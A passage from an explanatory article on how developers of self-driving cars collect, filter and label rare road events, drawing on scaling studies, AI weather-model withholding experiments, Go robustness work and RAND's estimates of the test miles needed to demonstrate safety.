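The closed-loop test was also less reassuring than Waymo's. On two simulated highways with hardly any traffic, the distance the car covered before leaving the road grew until the network had 256 hours of training data, then levelled off at around one kilometre. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to the car drifting into positions a human driver would have avoided, where the training data contain no example of how to get back. Because the recorded drivers were competent, another thousand hours of similar driving would add few such examples.

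Researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and their academic partners saw a similar split between open-loop and closed-loop results when they trained on up to 4 million clips, about 30,000 hours (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). Open-loop error fell by 12% with each doubling of the data (a scaling exponent of 0.188). In 100 closed-loop scenes, safety rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 clips.

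It is not clear why Waymo's closed-loop results kept improving. One possible reason is that its networks received the same kind of object lists in the simulator as in training, whereas the other two simulators had to imitate what cameras record. But when Naumann and colleagues altered their training images to resemble the simulator's more closely, their results still plateaued. Another possible reason is that Waymo enlarged its networks along with the data, though NVIDIA tried larger planning components without success.

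### More of the rare kind

Zheng and colleagues sorted their clips into 23 scenario types, so they could also add examples of a particular type. They chose two types on which the network did badly and raised the number of clips of each while keeping the total at 2 million.

| Scenario type | Clips of that type | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change involving a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
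| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a highway from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

In the second case, fewer than 2,000 extra clips cut the error by about a quarter. According to the study's overall curve, cutting the average error by as much would take 4.5 times the total data, or about 7 million more clips. This is the strongest experimental evidence here for collecting data selectively. It also fits the signal-to-noise argument that raising the share of a rare input helps far more than adding data in the usual proportions.

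The result depends on knowing which type to collect, because someone first had to define the category, notice that the network did badly on it and find more recordings. Even the rarer type made up about one clip in 3,000, which is common compared with the million-to-one events that worry Liu and Feng. Zheng and colleagues don't report what happened to the other 21 types, whose shares fell slightly.

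### Variety and quantity

Ten thousand recordings from one street are a lot of data with little variety. Driving studies usually count hours or clips, which doesn't distinguish quantity from variety. Robotics researchers have separated the two, because they can choose where to make each recording.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, had people use a hand-held gripper to demonstrate tasks such as pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in every place. They trained robots on data from 1 to 32 of these places, varying the share of demonstrations used from a small fraction to all of them, and tested the robots in eight new environments with new objects.

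Adding places kept improving performance, roughly along a power law, but adding demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. Using a quarter of the demonstrations gave about the same performance as using all of them. In another experiment with 16 places and 64 objects, performance levelled off at around 800 demonstrations, although more than 6,400 were available.

Lin and colleagues used this to design a data collection procedure with 32 places, one object in each, and 50 demonstrations per object. They tested it on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robots succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in unfamiliar surroundings.

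For a driving company, this suggests that another thousand trips along a familiar route would help much less than a few trips somewhere new. These tests don't show that variety solves the problem of rare events, because the new rooms were ordinary ones and the objects always belonged to the category in the demonstrations. A robot that fails one time in ten also has many common problems left to fix before the rare ones matter much. A score of 99% on the mouse task would take an estimated 1,191 places, about 37 times as many as the experiment used, and that estimate extrapolates from a line fitted to only six points.

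### Withholding a kind of event

Researchers can test how a system handles an unfamiliar situation by leaving that situation out of its training data. Zheng and colleagues left out two scenario types, steering round an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. A network trained on 50,000 clips of other types did worse on these two than on similar types it had trained on. With 2 million such clips, the gap mostly closed, and the error for highway obstacles was lower than for some types in the training set.

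Zheng and colleagues explain this by saying that the network combined things it had learned separately, such as driving fast on highways and steering round obstacles at low speed. This offers hope for cases like the road worker with the loose stop sign, where every component is familiar. However, the comparison is weaker than it looks, because some scenario types are easier to predict than others. A better test would compare the error on highway obstacles with and without examples of them in training, but the paper shows that comparison only in a few pictures of planned paths. The network was also tested only in open loop, which measures how well it predicted the human's path but not whether it would have got past the obstacle.

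The most careful withholding experiment comes from weather forecasting. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather six hours at a time, on weather from 1979 to 2015. They left out every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger tropical storms have lower air pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly every hurricane or typhoon of Category 3 or above. They then tested the network on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

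That cut removed a quarter of the data, so the smaller training set alone could have made the forecasts worse. As a control, they trained another version after removing the same number of samples at random while keeping all the strong storms. For two more versions, they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin each. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, making 25 networks in all.

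| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, sparing strong storms | About the same |
| Strong storms everywhere | Storms barely got past the strongest level left in training |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific | Many storms there reached Category 5 strength |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic | Many storms there reached Category 5 strength |

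When the training data had no strong storms anywhere, the storms the network predicted typically grew to about the limit of that data, and then their growth slowed sharply. If the forecast started from a storm already beyond the limit, the network predicted that it would weaken. A forecaster would have seen a prediction of a moderate hurricane and no sign that anything was wrong. All the versions of the network were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker storms, so the usual scores would not have exposed the problem.

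Removing strong storms from one basin was less damaging than removing them from every basin, because the data still included the same physical process elsewhere. Tropical storms in both the Atlantic and the Pacific draw their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, so the network could learn how an intense storm develops in one ocean and apply this in another. When all intense tropical storms were removed, the network had no examples of how the process continues beyond Category 2.

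The network seems to have needed an example of the same process at comparable strength, from any location. The version trained without strong tropical storms still trained on plenty of storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low, but these did not help. Those storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, and their winds relate to pressure differently.

If driving works in a similar way, a self-driving car trained on data from floods in one city has a fair chance of handling floods in another, but a car trained only on puddles may respond to deep water as if it were a large puddle.

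The experiment has some limits. The step from Category 2 to Category 5 is large, and the network might have managed a smaller step from Category 4. The one-basin versions also kept more strong storms in total than the global version. North Atlantic storms accounted for only about 9% of the samples removed in the global version, against 51% for Western Pacific storms, so the North Atlantic version still had most of the world's strong storms to learn from. The experiment also tested only one network, FourCastNet, which is an older one.

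In a follow-up, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested three newer AI weather models on a real storm, which dropped about 60 millimetres of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours in April 2024. The highest total for that area in the models' training data was 33 millimetres. Two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The researchers call learning from weaker events in the same place *extrapolation*, and learning from equally strong events in other places *translocation*. Either could explain the success, because similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

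To find out which, they trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which no similar storm outside the Dubai area had more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. They left the local records unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 millimetres, although the model still predicted the right winds and pressure patterns and was about as accurate as before on global weather.

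This supports translocation, but the test was harsher than the 2025 experiment, which removed strong storms from the data. This one kept the storms and attached false rainfall figures, training the network to predict that such storms never produce more than 30 millimetres. Even a network that could extrapolate might give the same low forecast after such training. The result is good evidence that what the network learns from other regions affects its forecast for Dubai, but weaker evidence that it could not have extrapolated if the strong storms had simply been absent.

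Having similar examples in the training data was not always enough. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 millimetres of rain for five storms that produced 90 to 100, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this error to neural networks' tendency to smooth out fine detail, which flattens peaks in rainfall. Collecting data on more storms would not necessarily correct this smoothing.

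Forecasts of strong cyclones have improved a good deal. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based forecast by a wider margin near cyclones than across the globe as a whole. WeatherNext Cyclones, the system in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. Its forecasts of storm intensity beat those of specialised regional models, which earlier global AI systems had not managed to do. As with Zheng's side roads, extra data on a known kind of event helped. Neither study withheld the strongest storms from training, so they don't show whether the newer models can forecast storms stronger than those they trained on, which FourCastNet could not do.

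### Training on known failures

The drive, fail and retrain approach assumes that fixing one failure also fixes similar ones, as did the example of 1,000 families in the previous section. Researchers can test this assumption in Go programs by training an opponent solely to find weaknesses that the fix missed.

Some Go programs play far better than any human, yet earlier researchers had trained opponents that could reliably beat them by exploiting particular weaknesses. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) trained a program that resisted the known attack. When they continued training the attacker against this program, the attacker learned to win again with a slight variant of its original strategy, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence.

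Go should be an easy domain for fixing failures by adding data, because the rules never change, no unfamiliar objects appear on the board, and a program can generate as many practice games as its developers can pay for. If a fix in Go fails to cover a close variant of the original failure, it would be rash to assume that one recording of a flooded underpass will prepare a self-driving car for other floods.

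The comparison with driving is limited, though, because an attacker searches for the remaining weak spots, while a car in ordinary traffic meets them only by chance. The experiment shows that such spots still existed and were easy to find, but not how often a program would run into them in normal play. For a car, that frequency is most of what matters.

### Borrowing rare examples from elsewhere

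Lin's robots learned from 32 places, but the part of the network that processes images had already trained on a large general collection of pictures. When Lin and colleagues trained that part from scratch instead, the score on the pouring task dropped from 0.90 to 0.03. Thirty-two places were enough only because the network already had a general ability to interpret images.

Driving companies hope to go further with *vision-language models*, which train on large collections of images and text and can answer questions about a picture. Flooded roads are rare in data from car sensors but common in news photographs, so a model might learn about floods even if no company has recorded one.

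Broadly pretrained models still do worse on concepts that are rare in their pretraining data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well such models recognised a concept with how often it had appeared in their training data, and found that each tenfold increase in appearances brought a roughly constant gain in accuracy. Broad pretraining should therefore help most with hazards that people often photograph and write about, and less with the road worker with the loose stop sign, who is probably rare on the internet too.

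Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision, where the car has to work out what the gestures mean. Waymo uses vision-language models for this kind of reasoning and says that finding every edge case on the road is impossible. In *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, Kannan (2026) of Motional argues that a driving model must be able to reason through a situation it has never encountered, as a human would. Motional has released 20,000 clips of unusual events with written explanations of what matters in each scene and what the car should do. The announcement gives reasons for this approach but no test scores.

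Measuring progress also requires a suitable test. *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo benchmark, consists of 4,021 clips, about 12 hours in all, of situations with a frequency below 0.03%. Benchmarks usually score a planned path by its distance from the recorded one, which penalises other good responses. For *WOD-E2E*, human raters judged several possible paths, and a model scores well if its path is close to one they preferred. This makes the score fairer, but the test is still open-loop.

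A vision-language model must also recognise a hazard every time one appears. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this consistency outside driving in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture or naming the colours of letters in a neon sign. More than half of the questions are about images, and all come in groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

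The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, they had an estimated 86% chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The weakest of the 18 models had an estimated 19% chance.

Some of this drop occurs because small error rates add up over 16 answers. The questions are also a biased sample, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model got wrong while the questions were being written. The results do not show that people are more consistent. Human volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them to repeat the test. If their mistakes were independent, they would get four questions in a row right only about 68% of the time.

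The kinds of mistake are more informative for driving. About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Partly hidden objects repeatedly caused errors. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with text. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, switching from low to high reasoning effort raised the consistent score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 points on vision. If a model mistakes floodwater for wet asphalt, reasoning about how to respond to a flood is of little use.

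In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed the detail that had changed. A car would make the same kind of mistake if it treated the road worker's sign as an ordinary stop sign.

Querying a model repeatedly would fix only some of these errors. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A car with enough time could reduce the second kind of error by querying the model several times and taking the majority answer. For the first kind, it would get the same wrong answer each time.

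When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group of four close variants, it usually failed on just one and answered the other three correctly every time. A developer who sees a model answer correctly on one clip of a rare hazard therefore learns fairly little about how it will do on the next clip of the same hazard.

### Events nobody thought to withhold

Sun and colleagues could remove every strong hurricane because weather records include air pressure, and a single pressure threshold identified them all. To remove floods from a driving archive, someone would first have to think of floods and then find every example. Experiments that withhold data therefore test events that people can already name. Their results apply to an unforeseen event only through a general rule, such as that a network can handle an event if its data contain the same process at comparable strength. It is hard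 to say whether an event meets that condition before knowing what the event is.

Developers would learn more from withholding many types than from withholding one or two. Zheng and colleagues left out 2 of their 23 types, and both combined things that remained in the data. If they had left out each type in turn, they could have reported the share that the network handled without any examples. That share would estimate how often the network would handle an unforeseen type, if unforeseen types resemble the ones on the list. The estimate would probably be too high, because types common enough to have names are likely to be easier than the rest.

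Such experiments are harder to run on vision-language models. Nobody can reliably find every picture of a flooded road in a collection taken from the web, and retraining the model without them would take far more computation than training FourCastNet, which took a week on four processors for each of the 25 versions.

The Dubai storm suggests a way to avoid both problems. It happened after the models' training data ended, so it was missing from that data without anyone having to think of it. A driving company could run a similar test by keeping a fixed copy of its network, collecting the unexpected events its fleet meets over the following year, and testing the old copy on them in closed-loop simulation. Someone would still have to notice and reconstruct these events, and the rarest might not occur within the year. But the test cases would come from real driving, and some would be events nobody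 had anticipated.

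## Records of what it takes to collect rare events

A fleet of cars will pass rare events without anyone looking for them, but turning those events into training data takes work. A car has to detect the event and save the recording. People or software then have to find the recording, label it, and check that training on it helped.

### Tesla's data engine

In 2021, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI team, gave an unusually detailed account of this work in a conference talk about the company's "data engine". The immediate goal was to judge the distance and speed of other road users with cameras alone, so that Tesla could stop putting radar in its cars.

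A car cannot upload everything it records. Karpathy's data set averaged 1.5 gigabytes per ten-second clip, which would come to 540 gigabytes for an hour of driving. Tesla therefore used *triggers*, programs in the car that save a clip when they detect a particular condition. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) and Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* (2021), the work went roughly like this:

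1. Engineers train a network and install it in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it makes predictions but does not control anything.
2. Triggers compare those predictions with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour, and save clips where something looks wrong.
3. Away from the car, much larger networks label the objects in each clip, and people check and correct the labels.
4. Engineers turn the wrong predictions into tests, add similar clips to the training data and train again.

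The team spent four months developing 221 triggers and repeated the loop seven times, collecting one million clips that contained six billion labelled objects. Even at one second per label, labelling by hand would have taken 1.7 million hours, so automatic labelling was essential. Karpathy did not say how much correction people had to do. According to CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021), Tesla described at another event that year how it had collected and labelled 10,000 clips within a week, a job that would have taken people several months.

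Software can label so well because it can use later frames to label earlier ones. If dust hides a truck for a second, later frames show where the truck was. This works for anything the rest of the recording shows, such as how far away something was. It doesn't establish whether the driver responded correctly, which is often the most important thing for the network to learn from a strange event.

### The cost of a thousand examples

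If an event occurs once per 50 million miles, a developer who wants 1,000 examples needs cars to drive 50 billion miles. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Tesla's customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. At that rate, 50 billion miles would take 4.7 years. Waymo's 200 million miles without a driver would have produced about four examples.

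The developer can collect many kinds of event on the same miles. With 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per 50 million miles, the fleet would meet one every 5,000 miles and would finish with about 1,000 examples of each. But the labelling work grows with the number of kinds. At ten minutes per clip, 10 million clips take 1.7 million hours, or a year of work for about 830 people.

That is expensive but feasible, since Mobileye's team of more than 2,500 annotators could do it in four months. However, labelling a clip in ten minutes already requires a lot of automatic labelling, because a 20-second clip at ten frames a second contains 200 images.

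Reviewing false alarms could easily take more time than labelling. If the trigger for each kind of event also fires by mistake once every 100,000 miles, it saves 500 false clips for every real one. If a person needs 30 seconds to reject a false clip, collecting 1,000 real examples means spending about 4,200 hours rejecting false ones. For 10,000 kinds of event, the total is 42 million hours, or 25 times the labelling time. A trigger for an event this rare has to be extremely precise, or a second filter has to remove most of what it saves.

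The figure of 1,000 examples is a guess, but probably a reasonable one. In the Li Auto experiment, going from 643 to 2,569 clips of cars joining a highway cut the error by only a quarter. The assumption that all kinds of event are equally common is more of a problem. A kind that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many miles to collect, and a heavy-tailed distribution always contains even rarer kinds.

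### What a trigger can recognise

A trigger must already be able to detect some sign of the event it is supposed to catch. Some of Tesla's triggers were specific, such as one for entering or leaving a tunnel and one for cars with objects on top. Others detected disagreement between two cameras, or between a camera and the radar.

An audience member asked whether software could invent the triggers. Karpathy doubted it, saying that general triggers would not match the ways the network fails and that the difficulty of a tunnel is something "you as a person have to intuit".

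General triggers do have one advantage, which is that they can capture inputs no engineer anticipated. If a driver stops at the edge of a flooded underpass and the network would have carried on, the car saves the clip because their choices differ. But if the driver also mistakes the water for wet asphalt and carries on, the car saves nothing.

### How much survives the filters

Waymo and Motional have both published figures on how much of their driving data they kept. Waymo tested the filter behind *WOD-E2E*, its benchmark of rare situations, by running a set of rules and a language model over 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. People then kept about 30% of the 6,888 miles that remained, or roughly one mile in every 3,100 driven.

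Motional kept far more, 105 hours out of 10,000, according to Kannan. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *nuReasoning*. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that can interpret video, to examine more than 100,000 half-minute clips that engineers had already filtered. The model assigned each clip to one or more scenario types from a prepared list and scored its difficulty from 1 to 10. People reviewed the clips that scored 5 or higher and confirmed 82% of them.

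Motional's yield of 1% is about thirty times Waymo's 0.03%. The two companies probably differ more in what they count as unusual than in what their cars encounter. Roadworks make up a large share of Motional's clips, for example, and 81% of them scored only 5 or 6. About 80 clips (0.4%) scored 9 or 10, the range for extremely rare and dangerous events.

Even those 80 are common by the standard of the calculation above, at one per 125 hours of driving. At 25 miles per hour, 10,000 hours cover 250,000 miles. An archive that size would have about a 1 in 200 chance of containing an event that occurs once per 50 million miles.

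The filters can also miss rare events. Motional's list of types includes flooding and has an "other" category for anything not listed, but a clip scores well only if the unusual thing made the car brake, swerve, wait or otherwise change its behavior. This sensibly excludes an ambulance parked on a side street, but it also tends to exclude clips in which the driver should have reacted and didn't. Waymo's rules rely on automatic detection of nearby objects, so they can't select a clip because of an object that the detector missed.

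### What a complete search finds

People don't normally look at the clips a filter rejects, so they don't see what it missed. In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having annotators inspect all 423,798 images taken from 11 existing driving data sets and mark 90 kinds of rare object and scene. The annotators spent over a minute on each image, so the first pass alone took more than 7,000 hours. The whole project lasted eight months.

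Each of the 30 rarest kinds appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images with public labels. In *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, Mostipak counted nine images with donkeys, and six labels for medical staff in the whole collection. People would recognise either at once, and a car that failed to recognise a paramedic in the road could kill someone.

Since the researchers know where everything is, they can measure how much an automatic search would have found. They gave eight image-search models a written description of each kind. If a kind appears in 100 images, the best model's first 100 results would contain only about 18 of them on average. Some mistakes were understandable, such as returning ambulances for medical staff and views through a dirty windscreen for fog. The benchmark did not include large models such as the one Motional used, which might do better at a higher cost per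 image. Either way, the searches covered only things that somebody had already named and described.

Crashes are harder still to collect, because nobody can ethically stage realistic ones with people in the cars. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (Zimmer et al., 2025) used cameras and laser scanners fixed beside a motorway near Munich, which observe every passing vehicle. The published data set contains ten crashes. Zimmer and colleagues also ran their detection software on 128 days of recordings with about 832,000 vehicles, and it found 3,748 vehicles standing in a driving lane and 120 breakdowns. The rule-based part of the software recognises only rear-end collisions, so it could have missed other kinds of crash. The recordings also show each crash from the roadside, whereas a self-driving car would have to recognise it from behind.

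### Ten billion miles

Tesla can reasonably answer that these archives are tiny. Its fleet drives 29 million supervised miles a day, so it encounters an event that occurs once per 50 million miles about every two days. Triggers can also run during manual driving. Merritt, summarizing a talk by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, gives the fleet's total as 500 years of driving every day. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 110 million miles a day, and the fleet would take 15 months to drive 50 billion miles.

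Tesla's customers pay for the cars and do the driving. When engineers think of a new hazard, they can send a trigger to cars already on the road, in far more places than a test fleet could visit. That variety may be more useful than the mileage, given how much new places helped the robots that learned to pour water. Even Electrek, which is usually sceptical of Tesla's promises, thinks no competitor can replicate this advantage. However, Mobileye reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles.

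It is less clear how much data would be enough. In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "safe unsupervised" driving would require roughly 10 billion miles of data. He had earlier said 6 billion, and Tesla already had about 7 billion, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026).

Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles in spring 2026. In August its robotaxi service still had only about two dozen cars (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week*). The service's total mileage without a safety monitor in the car rose from 380,000 miles by late July to over a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By 26 November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat robotaxis without a steering wheel, in Texas, but riders had spotted only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*).

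On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but did not make clear how many were unsupervised. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, the Cybercab was then operating only in Austin and Dallas and was due to start in Miami on 10 December.

Customers' own cars still needed a supervising driver. In October, Tesla moved its target for letting them drive unsupervised to the second quarter of 2027. The target covers only cars that join the robotaxi fleet inside its service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Musk was nevertheless "99% confident" that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027 (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*).

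This history is weak evidence against fleet data, because training and testing take time after the miles are collected, and the unsupervised service did expand within months of the fleet passing the mark. It is better evidence against using a mileage total to decide when enough data has been collected. Ten billion miles would yield about 200 examples of an event that happens once every 50 million miles, and only if the cars detected every one. The total also doesn't measure how often new kinds of event will still turn up. A falling estimate of that rate, known as the missing mass, would be a much more convincing milestone.

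### Choosing what to label

A developer can also get more from the recordings it already has by labelling the unusual ones first. Developers usually choose examples on which the network is uncertain. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo argue in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) that this method mixes up two causes of uncertainty. The network can be uncertain about a strangely shaped truck because such trucks are *rare*, and more examples would help. It can also be uncertain about a car almost completely hidden behind a bus, which is *hard* because the sensors don't receive enough information, so more examples would help very little.

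To estimate rareness, they train a detector on a small labelled set, then use it to find objects in unlabelled recordings and represent each one as a list of numbers, x. A second model, called a normalising flow, learns how densely these lists are distributed and assigns each object a probability density, p(x). The rareness score is −log p(x), so an object unlike the others gets a high score.

They also trained five detectors from different random starting points and looked for objects on which the five disagreed. They discarded objects that were more than 50 metres away or had returned few laser points, to remove the hard cases.

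People then label the objects with the highest scores, while software labels everything else. In the main experiment, people had already labelled 10% of the data, and the method selected another 3% for them to label. On large vehicles, which are rare in the data, average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) rose from 0.44 to 0.57. Having people label all the data gave 0.60, so the extra 3% closed about four-fifths of the gap.

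This partly answers the objection about triggers, because nobody had to write "strangely shaped truck" on a list. However, the detector still has to detect an object before the method can score it. The method also scores objects one at a time, so it might rate every part of the scene with the road worker's loose stop sign as common.

### Mobileye's scenario boosting

Mobileye's tool, Meteor, works with whole scenes and starts from the network's failures. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's account, a vision-language model first describes millions of hours of driving, with about 120 words and a set of scores for each clip, which makes the whole archive searchable. An AI agent then examines a failure and guesses at its cause. In one example, it guesses that the network misses pedestrians whose head or legs are hidden. The agent searches for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden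 by car hood", and runs the network on the results. If the network does significantly worse on them than on average, the agent accepts the guess and sends the clips to training.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua express the aim as a formula. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which barely registers a scene as rare as a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. Classical *boosting*, an older technique, concentrates on the examples with the worst loss, but then one wrongly labelled image can absorb all the attention. Their *scenario boosting* takes the average within each scenario and the worst case across scenarios:

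minimise over θ: max over s in S of E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here θ is the network's parameters, f_θ(x) is its output on input x, y is the correct answer, and ℓ is the loss. S is the set of named scenarios, and G(s) supplies varied examples of scenario s, either from the archive or from a generator of artificial scenes.

A network that ignored fallen motorcyclists would have a high loss on that scenario, however rarely it occurred, so scenario boosting would address that scenario first. Averaging the loss within the scenario protects against bad labels, because one mislabelled clip among hundreds hardly changes the average.

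The formula doesn't separate hard scenarios from rare ones, as Jiang and colleagues do. If the worst scenario is hard but not rare, such as pedestrians completely hidden behind vans, more examples won't reduce its loss much, and it will stay ranked above other scenarios. The formula also ignores how often a scenario occurs and how much harm it does, which both matter to a developer with a limited budget. These problems look fixable, for example by ranking scenarios by how much their loss can still fall. Mobileye's posts give examples of what Meteor finds but no error rates from before and after its use, so it is hard to tell how well it works.

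### Whether the tail is enumerable

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail, despite its size, is "enumerable" for anyone with suitable tools for describing scenes. This is true in the mathematical sense but almost trivial, because a program could list everything that finite sentences can describe by printing every possible sentence in order of length. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10¹⁵ five-word phrases, most of them nonsense. A developer needs a list short enough to work through and some reason to think that it leaves out little of importance.

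Mobileye makes the claim easier to defend by limiting what the list must include. For Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, a reproducible error is by definition a scenario that the agent can name. In its companion post, the company describes traffic as having "effectively infinite variation" but excludes "black swan" events, which are combinations too unlikely for anyone to realistically train for. The remaining events may well be enumerable, but a car will still meet some of the excluded ones.

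Meteor also starts from failures in Mobileye's own training data. If no car has recorded a hazard, the agent has no failure to examine, and nothing prompts the scene generator to produce that hazard. If the labels are missing or wrong, a real failure can be counted as a success.

Mobileye could test the claim much as a developer would estimate the missing mass, by measuring what share of new failures fit no existing name after each further million hours of driving. If that share fell steadily towards zero, the tail would be enumerable for practical purposes. If it levelled off at 20%, for example, one new failure in five would still be of a new kind. Either result would be more informative than the essay's examples of odd scenes, such as an aeroplane on a road.

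### Demonstrating safety by driving

Collecting data to improve a car is different from driving to show that it is safe. For training, the useful miles are those on which something unusual happens, and a developer can discard the rest. Showing that the car is safe also requires the uneventful miles, because they count toward the denominator of the accident rate. Curated data sets therefore cannot provide this evidence. Huang and colleagues warn that the scores in theirs do not reflect how often events occur in routine driving.

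The standard calculation comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, where Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car causes deaths at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without any is (1 − λ)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−λn). Suppose the car is only as safe as human drivers, so that λ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. To rule this out with 95% confidence, the chance of a clean record under that assumption must fall to 5%:

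e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/λ = 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years, or about 275 million miles, to meet the standard if there were no deaths. With one death, they would need about 435 million miles.

Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes far longer, because the difference has to be larger than chance would explain. Suppose the car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. The car's count would vary randomly by roughly the square root of 43, or 6.6. The expected gap of 11 is only just large enough to pass a test at 95% confidence, so the car has an even chance of failing. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing.

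The expected gap grows in proportion to the miles driven, but the random variation grows only with their square root, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed to detect it. A car that is 5% better than people would need 215 billion miles.

| What the test drive must show (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no such event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
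| Rate below the human rate, if the car is truly 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries and crashes require fewer miles because they are more common. Waymo's driverless mileage already exceeds every figure in the last two columns, but it is far below the 11 billion miles for deaths.

Kalra and Paddock's estimates in years assume a fleet of 100 cars, which now looks small. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that 100,000 cars driving for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, while RAND's fleet would need 400 years. Tesla's customers, at 29 million miles a day, would cover 11 billion in about 13 months. But those customers are supervising, so their record measures the safety of the car and the driver together. It can be nearly useless for showing that the car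 would be safe alone, even if it is excellent for finding floods.

Software updates create another difficulty. If they change a car a great deal during 11 billion miles of driving, developers have to argue that the older miles still count, or start again. The human benchmark also changes. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Demonstrating safety by driving has a major advantage over collecting scenarios for unanticipated events, because nobody has to list the events in advance. If a driverless fleet covers 275 million miles without a death, that record puts an upper limit on the combined risk of death from every kind of event, including kinds that no engineer has thought of. The limit holds only for similar roads, weather and software, so a record without deaths in Phoenix would provide little assurance about driving in a Boston winter.

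## Simulation studies

Simulated miles are far cheaper than real ones. Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles, compared with 200 million driverless miles on roads. Developers use simulation to train systems on rare events, such as floods, and to estimate how often a system fails. Simulated floods have to be realistic for both purposes. Developers can include them in training as often as they like, but to estimate a failure rate they also need to know how often real cars encounter floods.

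### Replaying a log and closing the loop

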